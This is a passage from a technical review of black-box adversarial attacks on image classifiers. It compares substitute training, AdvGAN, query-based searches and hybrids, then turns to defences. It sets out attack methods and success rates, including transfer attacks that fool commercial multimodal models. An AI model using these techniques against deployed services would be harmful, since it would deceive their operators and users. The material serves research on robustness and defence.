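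The set doubles every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To save queries, the attacker can let the set double for $\sigma$ rounds and then add only $\kappa$ images per round, each made from a randomly chosen image in the set. Starting from $n$ images, $\rho$ rounds then take $n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$ queries. With $n = 100$, $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, ten rounds take 3,600 queries.

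The researchers attacked three hosted services by running FGSM on the finished substitute, with a budget of 0.3, for 10,000 test digits:

| Service | Accuracy before the attack | Substitute | Misclassified adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 94.97% | Neural network, starting from 150 MNIST test images | 84.24% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | Logistic regression, 800 queries | 96.19% |
| Google | 92% | Logistic regression, 800 queries | 88.94% |

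The researchers created the three targets themselves by uploading MNIST to each service, so nobody was using these classifiers for real work. The rates include digits that the targets would have misclassified anyway, about 5% to 8% of the total. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, which probably made it easy to copy with another logistic regression. A neural-network substitute with the same 800 queries reached 87.44% against Amazon's model.

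Even so, 800 queries for 10,000 images is fewer than one query per ten images. The attack didn't need MNIST images either. When the researchers started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop's trackpad, MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples, although the substitute recognised only 67% of ordinary test digits.

In a test on German traffic signs, about a third of the adversarial examples that fooled a substitute failed to transfer to the target. At the same budget, the examples fooled three substitutes more than 98.9% of the time but the target only 64% to 69% of the time.

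### AdvGAN against transferred examples

Xiao and colleagues compared AdvGAN directly with transfer attacks only on targets hardened by adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates against three versions of this defence. "Optimisation" is the slow method that searches for each perturbation separately:

| Defence | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, optimisation | MNIST, AdvGAN | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, optimisation | CIFAR-10, AdvGAN |
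|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 3.1% | 3.5% | 11.5% | 13.58% | 10.8% | 15.96% |
| Ensemble training | 2.5% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 10.49% | 9.6% | 12.47% |
| Iterative training | 2.4% | 2.5% | 12.2% | 22.96% | 21.70% | 24.28% |

AdvGAN had more access to the target model than the other two methods did. On MNIST, it trained its shadow model on the outputs of the target, model B, while the other two generated their examples on model A and never queried B. On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN queried the ResNet, while the others generated their examples on the Wide ResNet.

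AdvGAN also seems to have queried the undefended version of the target, since under the paper's threat model the attacker doesn't know about the defence and attacks the original model. Its examples then had to transfer from that model to the defended version, just as the baselines' examples had to transfer from another model.

Another result makes it doubtful that the queries explain AdvGAN's lead on MNIST. When Xiao and colleagues gave AdvGAN the undefended model B's weights, its examples fooled the hardened versions of B only 5.8% to 7.2% of the time, less often than in the black-box attack. If information about B explained the lead, the weights should have helped at least as much as B's answers to the queries. The lead may instead come from the shadow model, which used model C's architecture. AdvGAN's examples made on C itself fooled C's hardened versions 12.6% to 18.7% of the time, so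 that architecture may be a better basis for attacks. The researchers could have tested this by running FGSM and the optimisation method on AdvGAN's shadow model.

On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN's lead over the better baseline is only 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues don't give the hardened models' accuracy on unaltered images. If the success rates include every wrong answer, some of these successes are images the models would have misclassified without the attack.

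The AdvGAN paper doesn't compare its attack with transfer attacks on undefended targets, where AdvGAN does best. The closest comparison is with its own static version, which may be an unusually weak baseline on CIFAR-10. In the dual-student study, an ordinary transfer attack succeeded more often than the static version did on that dataset, without any queries and with less than half of AdvGAN's perturbation budget. The targets and attacks differed, but the gap between static and dynamic distillation probably overstates how much joint training improves on a good transfer attack.

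### Whether joint training is a transfer attack

Xiao and colleagues write that Papernot's method still relies on transferability and that AdvGAN doesn't. They argue this because AdvGAN queries the target with the generator's own outputs and uses the responses to correct the shadow model. The attacker also doesn't need to hope that an image will transfer if they have already sent it to the target and seen whether it works.

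The generator still gets its gradients only from the shadow model, and after training, each new altered image has to fool the target without first being tested on it.

The success rate can be split into two parts:

$$P(\text{target fooled}) = P(\text{both fooled}) + P(\text{only the target fooled})$$

$$P(\text{both fooled}) = P(\text{shadow fooled}) \cdot P(\text{target fooled} \mid \text{shadow fooled})$$

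The last factor measures transfer. In Papernot's traffic-sign test, it was roughly two thirds. Dynamic distillation is meant to raise this factor, but the attack still depends on it. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often AdvGAN fools its shadow model, so the factor's value for AdvGAN is unknown. Attacks that use zeroth-order gradient estimation don't need transfer at all, because they get the direction of each change from the target's own outputs.

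AdvGAN is a transfer attack whose surrogate has been fitted to a single target. Its claimed independence from transfer holds in a narrower sense, because its examples need to fool only that target, not classifiers in general.

### Generators that never query the target

An attacker can also train a generator on a known classifier and use its outputs against an unknown one. *CAG* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) does this with a single generator for all target classes, whereas AdvGAN needs one for each. During training, CAG randomly deletes parts of the perturbation before adding it to the image, so the generator can't rely on a precise pattern that works on only one classifier.

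Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, replaced AdvGAN's generator with a small network that alters the image in five steps. Each step adds a small learned change, much as an iterative attack adds a small multiple of the gradient's sign:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + 0.01 \, F(x_n, t_n)$$

Here $F$ is the network and $t_n$ tells it which step it is on. In a variant called NODE-AdvGAN-T, they also trained the generator with a budget of 10/255 per pixel and then attacked with 15/255. They suggest that the tighter limit makes the generator learn patterns that work on more models. The table gives untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10, all without queries. NI-FGSM is an iterative version of FGSM with momentum:

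| Trained on → tested on | NI-FGSM | AdvGAN's generator | NODE-AdvGAN | NODE-AdvGAN-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 → VGG16 | 85.9% | 86.9% | 87.9% | 88.9% |
| DenseNet121 → VGG16 | 58.8% | 72.0% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| VGG16 → DenseNet121 | 50.1% | 34.7% | 40.6% | 65.9% |

The choice of known classifier made a large difference, and an attacker without queries can't find out which is best. With VGG16, AdvGAN's generator did worse than the gradient method, probably because it had overfitted to VGG16. The tighter training budget helped most in that case. However, the researchers chose the 10/255 budget by measuring success on three other networks that are also among their final targets, so a real attacker might do somewhat worse.

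Targeted attacks also transferred between networks. When trained on DenseNet121, AdvGAN's generator made three other networks predict the chosen wrong class in 65% to 75% of cases on average, and NODE-AdvGAN-T's did so in 90% to 94%. Xiao and colleagues had argued for joint training on the grounds that targeted attacks are difficult for methods based on transfer. These results weaken that argument, but they were obtained with nearly twice the perturbation budget that Xiao and colleagues used, and all the networks classify CIFAR-10.

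Xie and colleagues also write that AdvGAN's dynamic distillation has limited transfer efficiency, but they don't test it. Their AdvGAN baseline is a generator trained with full access to one network and then tried on others. Its weak results when trained against VGG16 show that an attack can transfer poorly without queries to the target, but they aren't evidence about a shadow model trained on the target's outputs.

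### Hardened and distilled surrogates

The attacker can also look for a better public model to use as a surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* tested whether hardened networks make better surrogates, using eight surrogates and sixteen targets on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Hardened targets had an average accuracy of 48.09% on examples from ordinary surrogates and 13.16% on examples from hardened ones. For ordinary targets, the figures were 32.88% and 26.58%. The researchers found that hardened networks rely more on whole objects and less on fine texture, and they argue that perturbing such shared features fools more models.

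The results in *RobustBlack* match those in *Defense That Attacks* for hardened targets but conflict with them for ordinary ones. In *RobustBlack*, hardened surrogates raised success by an average of 6.4 percentage points against hardened targets and lowered it by 35.2 points against an ordinary ResNet-50. Differences in perturbation budget and hardening may explain the conflict. *RobustBlack* allowed changes of 4/255 per pixel and used strongly hardened surrogates, while *Defense That Attacks* allowed 16/255 and used surrogates hardened only against changes of 2/255. Mild hardening seems to help an attacker with a large budget, while strong hardening seems to make the surrogate too unlike an ordinary target.

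Among defended surrogates, more robustness doesn't reliably improve transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to a white-box attack and compared the ranking with how well examples made on them transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across nine attacks, with no consistent direction.

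Distillation from public models mainly saves time. Pradhan and colleagues distilled a small student from two larger networks. PGD examples made on the student fooled the target 95% of the time, compared with 96% for examples made on both teachers together. Making 10,000 examples took 33 seconds with the student and 200 seconds with the teachers. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 25 on the 0–255 scale. AdvGAN limited the change to 8 per pixel on CIFAR-10, so this result doesn't show that a distilled student can replace queries under AdvGAN's limit.

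### Transfer to large multimodal models

The strongest recent results for transfer without queries are against commercial models that describe images in words. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) alter a photograph in 300 steps so that five public vision models represent it much like a second, chosen photograph. They match both the whole images and groups of small patches. With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on average 75.0% of the time against six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2026, it succeeded 66.7% of the time against five newer models, ranging from 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

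These rates depend on a lenient definition of success. The target model described both the altered photograph and the chosen one, GPT-4o rated how similar the descriptions were, and a score of 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. When *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) applied a threshold of 0.9 to a related attack, the attack succeeded only 3.3% to 15.0% of the time, and the earlier methods in the comparison did worse. Current transfer attacks can often make a commercial model mention the wrong subject, but they seldom make it describe the chosen photograph closely.

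*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both images and captions using one public model, then asked other models whether each pair matched. One of three earlier attacks fooled two open Qwen models about 65% of the time and an open LLaVA model 91% of the time, and the paper's own attack did better. All three earlier attacks scored 90% to 91% on LLaVA, so part of that rate may reflect how readily LLaVA answers "no". Small models from the GPT-5 series were harder to fool than those from the GPT-4.1 series.

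Generators have not yet shown an advantage here. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, AnyAttack, which uses self-supervised training to produce targeted examples on a large scale, succeeded 0.6% of the time against the six commercial models. Jia and colleagues developed a rival attack, so this one result isn't conclusive, but the gap is very large. AdvGAN's approach would also need changes, because its matching loss requires a probability for each of a fixed list of classes and these models return free text.

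### When queries are worth spending

*RobustBlack* offers the clearest comparison of attacks with and without queries, at a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. LGV uses no queries and makes its examples on many variants of one surrogate. BASES uses the target's answers to reweight a group of surrogates. TREMBA trains a generator on surrogates and then uses queries to search for the best input to it. Square changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, without any surrogate:

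| Attack | Queries the target | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Hardened ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | No | 90.1% | 2.9% |
| BASES | Yes | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| TREMBA | Yes | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| Square | Yes | 79.0% | 16.1% |

Queries gave no advantage against the ordinary network. An attacker who faces an undefended classifier of everyday photographs should start with public models and use queries only to check whether the adversarial examples work.

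Against the hardened network, queries helped only the attack that derived its search directions from the target itself. BASES and TREMBA also queried the target, but their surrogates were ordinary networks that stayed unchanged. Adding hardened networks to BASES's surrogate group recovered some of the lost performance, raising its success rate from 1.3% to 12.6% against one of the strongest defended models. Joint training might achieve something similar by fitting the shadow model to the hardened target's answers, but none of these studies tests this, and the shadow model could also become hard to fool.

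Training a substitute on queries makes most sense when no public model resembles the target and the attacker has many inputs to alter. Malware detectors are a good example, since their features and labels are seldom public. Papernot's attack used 800 queries, which shows that a simple target can require few. Joint training is worth the extra queries if examples that fool the finished substitute keep failing on the target. The attacker can check this by sending the target a small batch of them.

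## Comparison with attacks that query the target for each input

An attacker can also search for each adversarial input separately, without a generator, using the target's outputs to guide the search. These attacks need no training data, and most need no copy of the target. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use soft labels, from decision-based attacks, which use only the top class.

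### Searching with the target's probabilities

ZOO, one of the first widely used score-based attacks, estimates the gradient that a white-box attacker would get from backpropagation. It moves one pixel value up and down by a small amount $h$ and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ changes only value $i$, so each value takes two queries. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. A full gradient would therefore take 536,406 queries, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every step. ZOO uses fewer queries per step by updating only a few values at a time. Most later attacks of this type measure the loss along random directions instead, as DFME does when it trains its generator.

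Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Under an $L_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$, it first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel by $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. It then tries a square of random position and colour and keeps it only if it lowers the margin

$$b_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} b_k(x')$$

where $b$ is the target's vector of probabilities and $y$ the correct class. Suppose the target gives the correct class 0.60 and the runner-up 0.30. A square that changes these to 0.57 and 0.31 stays, because the margin falls from 0.30 to 0.26. The attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero. Each trial costs one query.

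According to Suya and colleagues, gradient estimation works better for finding the smallest possible perturbation of an image, and random search works better within a fixed perturbation budget, especially an $L_\infty$ one. AdvGAN's experiments use an $L_\infty$ budget, so Square Attack, which uses random search, is the more natural comparison.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

An attacker learns nothing from a hard label until it changes, so decision-based attacks work at the decision boundary, where small changes to the input flip the label. HopSkipJump starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise, and finds the boundary by binary search along the line between this image and the original. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

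From the boundary point $x_b$, the attack tries $B$ small random changes $u_j$ and averages them:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} z_j u_j, \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the target misclassifies } x_b + u_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The average points roughly straight out of the region that the target classifies correctly. HopSkipJump steps in that direction and then searches back towards the original, usually reaching a boundary point closer to the original than before. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes this as the usual pattern, except that some attacks use geometry instead of a gradient estimate. SurFree, for example, treats the boundary as flat and uses that assumption to work out where to search next.

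A score-based attack like Square Attack searches within the perturbation budget for an image that changes the target's label. HopSkipJump starts from an image that the target already labels differently from the original, then moves it closer to the original. Without a budget, its success rate is therefore close to 100% almost by construction, and the useful measure is the distance between the final image and the original.

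Attacks need more queries when the target returns only labels. For targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues report a 20% success rate for the best hard-label method within 10,000 queries, whereas attacks that use all the class probabilities almost always succeed within that limit.

The number of queries needed also varies a great deal between images. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, ran 29 query attacks against ResNet-50 and found images on which every attack failed or needed a very large number of queries. The hard images they examined lay far from the decision boundary. A per-input search can continue on such an image, whereas a generator without random inputs produces only one altered version of it.

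### Paying once or paying for every input

Let $Q$ be the number of queries used in training and $q$ the average number that a per-input attack uses. For $N$ inputs, joint training costs $Q$ queries and the per-input attack costs $qN$. If both succeed equally often, training is cheaper when

$$N > \frac{Q}{q}$$

Xiao and colleagues don't report how many queries AdvGAN used, so any figure for $Q$ has to come from elsewhere. The table borrows 20 million from DFME and 200,000 from the Stable Diffusion method of Shao and colleagues, both for CIFAR-10 classifiers. It also includes the 4 million that Suya and colleagues give as a minimum for DisGUIDE, and the 800 that Papernot and colleagues needed for a simple digit classifier. The entries are the numbers of inputs at which training pays off:

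| Training queries | 117 queries per input | 500 queries per input | 2,317 queries per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 200,000 | 1,710 | 400 | 87 |
| 4 million | 34,189 | 8,000 | 1,727 |
| 20 million | 170,941 | 40,000 | 8,632 |

The 500-query column matches the budget in recent ImageNet tests. The other two columns come from an experiment by Suya and colleagues, in which Square Attack averaged 2,317 queries alone and 117 with help from public models.

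All four training budgets cover training a copy of the target, not a generator of adversarial inputs, so the attacker still has to run a white-box attack on the copy for each input. This takes computing time but no more queries to the target, so the query calculation still holds.

AdvGAN's own query count might be nearer the lower budgets. An attacker who queries each of $m$ ordinary images once, and then queries its altered version in each of $R$ rounds, needs $m(1 + R)$ queries. With 10,000 images and 20 rounds, that is 210,000 queries, as many as an attack that uses 500 queries per input would need for 420 inputs. It is unknown whether 20 rounds would be enough.

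Equal success is a strong assumption, but the attacker can drop it by searching separately for the inputs on which the generator fails. If the generator fools the target on a share $s$ of the inputs, and the attacker spends one query checking each output, training pays off when

$$N > \frac{Q}{sq - 1}$$

AdvGAN fooled the CIFAR-10 ResNet 78.5% of the time. At that rate, with 200,000 training queries and 500 queries per search, the break-even point rises from 400 inputs to 511. The formula assumes that the inputs the generator fails on are no harder than average, which is optimistic, since it probably fails on the hard ones.

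An attacker with only a few inputs would do better to query the target for each one than to train a copy of it, unless the target is as easy to copy as Papernot's. With tens of thousands of inputs, training a copy can take fewer queries overall, even if the training itself takes many, provided that the service doesn't detect and block them first.

### What 500 queries can achieve

The most recent figures for small budgets come from *Contract And Conquer*, published in March 2026. Its attack, CAC for short, retrains a surrogate for one image at a time. The researchers compared it with other query attacks on 100 correctly classified images per target. Every attack had about 500 queries per image, or 300 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The table gives untargeted success rates with soft labels, followed by the average change to the most altered pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1:

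| Target | CAC | Square Attack | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 100%, 0.144 | 26%, 0.250 | 79%, 0.993 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100%, 0.122 | 98%, 0.250 | 94%, 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 100%, 0.050 | 85%, 0.250 | 98%, 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 100%, 0.056 | 82%, 0.250 | 96%, 0.920 |

On ImageNet, CAC's advantage over Square Attack is very large for ViT-B but only two images in a hundred for ResNet-50, which could easily be chance. ViT-B is a vision transformer, and Mahmood and Rathbun note that square perturbations are particularly effective against convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. But on CIFAR-10, Square Attack did about as well against ViT-B as against ResNet-50, although with more queries, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

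CAC's perturbations are large. On the 0–255 scale, it changed the most altered pixel by about 37 on average for ViT-B on ImageNet, while the limit was 8 for AdvGAN on CIFAR-10 and 4 for *RobustBlack*. Three of CAC's four ImageNet averages, counting the hard-label tests, exceed the stated limit of 0.125.

The attacks also worked under different limits. Sparse-RS may change a limited number of pixels by any amount, which is why its largest change is close to 1. The researchers list Square Attack's limit as 32/255, or 0.125, but report a change of 0.250 in every test. The $L_2$ lengths fit the larger figure. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.25 gives a length of 13.9, while changing them by 0.125 gives 6.9, and the reported average for ResNet-50 is 13.0. Square Attack therefore seems to have had twice its listed limit, which makes its 26% on ViT-B look worse.

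CAC had a different advantage, because for each image it could pick its training data from 10,000 others in the same data set, while Square Attack used no data. The query counts are also closer to the maximum allowed than to the number needed for a first success. After fooling the target, CAC shrinks its limit on the perturbation and uses the remaining queries to look for a closer example. Square Attack averaged exactly 500 queries on ResNet-50 despite succeeding on 98 images, so it evidently kept running too. An attacker who stopped at the first success would use fewer queries per input, so a generator would have to attack more inputs before it saved queries overall.

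With hard labels, nearly all the attacks succeeded on ImageNet, so the distances matter more. The table gives the averages:

| Attack | ResNet-50, largest change | ResNet-50, $L_2$ length | ViT-B, largest change | ViT-B, $L_2$ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | 0.153 | 35.1 | 0.165 | 49.3 |
| HopSkipJump, $L_2$ version | 0.539 | 48.8 | 0.685 | 70.1 |
| HopSkipJump, $L_\infty$ version | 0.361 | 73.3 | 0.563 | 106.1 |
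| GeoDA | 0.180 | 49.7 | 0.190 | 65.5 |
| PAR | not tested | not tested | 0.889 | 38.8 |

CAC made the smallest changes by the $L_\infty$ measure, but those of GeoDA, which relies on the geometry of the decision boundary, were nearly as small. PAR, designed for vision transformers, made smaller changes than CAC by the $L_2$ measure on ViT-B and used only 322 queries on average.

The researchers set HopSkipJump to use 100 queries for each gradient estimate, which leaves room for only about four steps, so the attack had little chance to work. The comparison omits SurFree, which would have been a better test of what labels alone can achieve with so few queries. Mahmood and Rathbun report that SurFree reduced distortion much faster than GeoDA, most clearly within the first 750 queries.

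### Hybrid attacks

CAC is a hybrid attack that uses the target's outputs to improve its surrogate. Many other hybrids use a surrogate to choose a starting point or promising directions for the search.

Suya and colleagues tested a simple hybrid that first attacked four public models, sent the resulting images to the target, and ran Square Attack only on those that failed to transfer. This reduced the average from 2,317 queries to 117, with a 100% success rate in both cases. ODS-RGF, a more elaborate hybrid using the same four models, needed 1,242 queries and succeeded 97.7% of the time. ODS-RGF had beaten Square Attack in its original evaluation, but Square Attack did not use the public models in that comparison.

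An average of 117 queries is what we would expect if 95% of the images transferred with one query each and the rest needed as many as usual, since $1 + 0.05 \times 2{,}317 \approx 117$. Most of the saving probably comes from images that never needed a search.

More ambitious hybrids learn in advance what adversarial perturbations look like. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes three of them:

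- CGAttack learns a distribution of perturbations for a given image on surrogate models. It carries over some of the learned parameters and updates the others with queries to the target.
- MCGAttack trains a generator across many surrogate tasks so that it can adapt to a new target after a few queries.
- DifAttack trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to separate an image's adversarial features from its visual ones. It then searches only over the adversarial features.

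In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the best score-based attack, MCGAttack, and the best decision-based attack, CISA, both used surrogates. CISA takes approximate gradients from its surrogate. They also found that most score-based methods before 2022 either raised the success rate or reduced the number of queries, while the newer hybrids did both.

MCGAttack is the method in that benchmark most similar to AdvGAN, because it uses the target's outputs to update its generator. But MCGAttack does most of its generator's training on surrogates beforehand, while AdvGAN trains its generator from the start against a copy of one particular target.

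Hybrid attacks blur the distinction between querying the target once in advance and querying it for each input. For each image it attacks, CAC uses about 300 of its queries to label ordinary images. An attacker with many images could instead label one fixed pool of 10,000 ordinary images and reuse the labels, which would save queries from the 34th attacked image onward. For the 100 test images on ViT-B, the total would fall from about 48,900 queries to 29,000. The surrogate would still have to be retrained for every attacked image, and using a single shadow model for all of them would be the next step towards AdvGAN.

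Ordinary surrogates help little against hardened targets, and extra queries don't make up for this. Even with four times as many queries, the two hybrid attacks in *RobustBlack* still did far worse on the hardened ResNet-50 than on the ordinary version. Against a hardened Swin-L, one of the best-defended models tested, Square Attack succeeded 8.7% of the time and none of the other 13 attacks exceeded 1.7%.

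### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Attacks that assume different resources should not be ranked together. Suya and colleagues place AdvGAN in the category that gives the attacker the most resources. It receives the full set of probabilities, may query the target before the final attack, and has plenty of data from the right distribution. HopSkipJump receives only labels, and Square Attack has no such data. If AdvGAN beat either of them, its extra resources could be the reason. Suya and colleagues recommend adapting the rival attack to use the same resources, as they did for Square Attack.

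Attacks presented as black-box can still depend on knowledge that the attacker wouldn't have. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) finds that the usual evaluation of transfer attacks assumes such knowledge, and proposes a framework that doesn't use prior knowledge.

The query budget has to include training and failed attempts. Zheng and colleagues average queries over successful attacks only, which can make a weak attack appear to need few queries. Suppose an attack fools 26 of 100 images after 100 queries each and uses 500 on each of the others. The average over successes is 100 queries, but the attack used 39,600 in total, or about 1,523 for each image it fooled.

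Suya and colleagues would also count running time. In their tests of transfer attacks, one method did slightly worse than another after the same number of steps but better after the same amount of time, because each of its steps took about half as long. Running time also matters for CAC, which retrains a network repeatedly for every image, but its results don't include running times. A trained generator would look very fast if the test left out the time spent training it.

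The attacks being compared must also have the same perturbation limit and target. Suya and colleagues found that attacks which almost always succeed with a limit of 16/255 can have success rates below 60% at 8/255. They recommend including targeted attacks and hardened models, because easy tests don't show the differences between attacks. The choice of images matters less if there are enough of them. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and the average results barely changed.

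None of the main comparisons puts joint training through such a test. *BlackboxBench* covers 59 attacks and 14,950 evaluations, but not AdvGAN. *RobustBlack* includes a generator trained on surrogates that never learn from the target. Suya and colleagues classify AdvGAN without running it, and Mahmood and Rathbun cover DaST but compile results from the original papers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) introduces a benchmark for attacks that never query the target, which by definition excludes joint training.

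A suitable test would give each method the same images, the same soft labels and, say, 200,000 queries in total. It would count how many of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 new inputs each method can alter to fool the target within the same limit. Until someone runs this test, the break-even figures are estimates that combine query counts from different targets and data sets.

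## Defences and how well they hold

An attack with a jointly trained generator works only if small input changes can cross the target's decision boundary, the target's outputs are detailed enough for the shadow model to copy, and the attacker can make enough queries to keep the copy accurate. A defender can make each of these conditions harder to meet, and can also retrain the target on altered inputs captured from earlier attacks.

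### Moving the boundary out of reach

Adversarial training changes the target itself. At each training step, the defender attacks the current model and trains it on the altered inputs with their correct labels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation looks for the most harmful change within the budget, usually with PGD, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that this change does little harm. Where the training works, no change within the budget moves the input across the decision boundary, so even a perfect copy of the target wouldn't help the attacker. Hiding probabilities or limiting queries only makes the boundary harder to find.

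Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this defence publicly with their *mnist challenge*. They trained a network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, published its architecture and training code, and kept the weights secret. Entrants altered the 10,000 MNIST test digits within the same limit and sent them to the organisers, who ranked the attacks by the network's accuracy on the altered digits.

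AdvGAN took first place in September 2017, but most of its attempts failed, as the network still classified 9,276 of the 10,000 altered digits correctly. The 724 errors also include any digits that the network would have got wrong without an attack. Xiao and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack placed first "with 92.76% accuracy", which is the network's accuracy on the altered digits but is easy to misread as the attack's success rate.

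| Attack on the challenge network | What the attacker used | Accuracy the network kept |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on an ordinary network | Transfer | 96.08% |
| PGD on three hardened copies | Transfer | 93.54% |
| AdvGAN | Transfer | 92.76% |
| PGD, one run with the Carlini-Wagner loss | The network's weights | 93.04% |
| Square Attack, 2020 | The network's scores | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack, 2021 | Weights available | 88.00% |

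Entrants to the challenge could not query the hardened network freely and received its predictions only for the files they submitted, so the challenge did not test joint training with open access to the target. Entrants could use the published code to train similar networks, as the runner-up did. Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they trained the shadow model for their entry.

AdvGAN still led the black-box leaderboard when it closed on 15 October 2017. Madry and colleagues then released the weights and opened a second leaderboard, where the best attack reduced accuracy to 88.00% in August 2021. Square Attack came within 25 digits of that result without using the weights, but it made up to a million queries per digit, in 50 runs of up to 20,000 each (*Square Attack*, 2019). The network still classified nearly nine in ten digits correctly under attacks far stronger than AdvGAN's.

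Hardened networks do less well on photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 of them from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The leaderboard measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes Square Attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. For ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the figures were 78.80% and 62.12%. In both cases, the attacks made the best network misclassify about a fifth of the images it had classified correctly. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss later progress.

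Both of these networks add MeanSparse, a step applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. A defence like this can look strong only because standard attacks don't account for it, so *MeanSparse* (2024) includes an attack designed around the method. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this attack reduced accuracy further than ordinary PGD did, but the network was still clearly more robust with MeanSparse than without it.

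Smaller networks trained with less compute are less robust. In November 2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reported 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The study used fast adversarial training, which replaces PGD's many steps with an attack that needs less compute. This training can fail suddenly, leaving the network with little resistance to stronger attacks. About half the runs failed until the researchers added a safeguard.

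Adversarial training makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so honest users get worse results. Bunzel compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that the adversarially trained networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

Black-box attacks usually succeed much less often than AutoAttack. In *RobustBlack*, AutoAttack succeeded 43.8% of the time against a hardened ResNet-50, while the best black-box attack succeeded 16.1% of the time. Robustness to AutoAttack is therefore a conservative estimate of robustness to black-box attacks, but it doesn't always rank defences correctly. A combination of a hardened network and an ordinary one came second on the leaderboard, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with much simpler adversarial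 training. The researchers suspect that examples made on ordinary surrogates exploit the ordinary half of the combination. Protection also weakens when perturbations exceed the usual budget. At 16/255, Square Attack and two others succeeded more than 20% of the time against simple adversarial training.

### Giving less informative answers

A service can make the shadow model harder to train by rounding its probabilities, distorting them or returning only the top class. These defences don't move the decision boundary, so adversarial examples made on another model still transfer.

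Rounding removes the most information when the target is confident. To two decimal places, $(0.998, 0.0015, 0.0005)$ becomes $(1.00, 0.00, 0.00)$, which carries no more information than a hard label. Near the decision boundary, $(0.512, 0.478, 0.010)$ becomes $(0.51, 0.48, 0.01)$ and loses almost nothing. Many of the images from AdvGAN's generator probably lie near the boundary, so rounding may not slow its updates much. Rounding should hurt DFME more, because it would erase most of the tiny output changes that DFME uses to estimate gradients.

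Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guardian*, measured several ways of distorting the probabilities. Their target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy, and the attackers had 20 million queries and used generators that make images from noise. The table gives the accuracy that honest users lose and the accuracy of two attackers' copies:

| Defence | Effect on the answers | Accuracy lost, percentage points | DFME's copy | DisGUIDE's copy |
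|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 88.1% | 94.0% |
| RS | Adds deceptive noise | 3.73 | 67.8% | 69.1% |
| MAD | Distorts the gradients that the attacker trains on | 0.38 | 70.5% | 69.6% |
| AM | Misleads users who send unusual inputs | 0.92 | 82.0% | 88.2% |
| APGP | Perturbs probabilities but preserves accuracy | 0.00 | 52.3% | 61.1% |
| DPreds | Flattens the probabilities but keeps their order | 0.00 | 53.5% | 61.2% |

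DPreds, which is part of Yang and colleagues' own defence, adds a constant $r$ to each of the $k$ probabilities and rescales them:

$$p''_i = \frac{p_i + r}{1 + kr}$$

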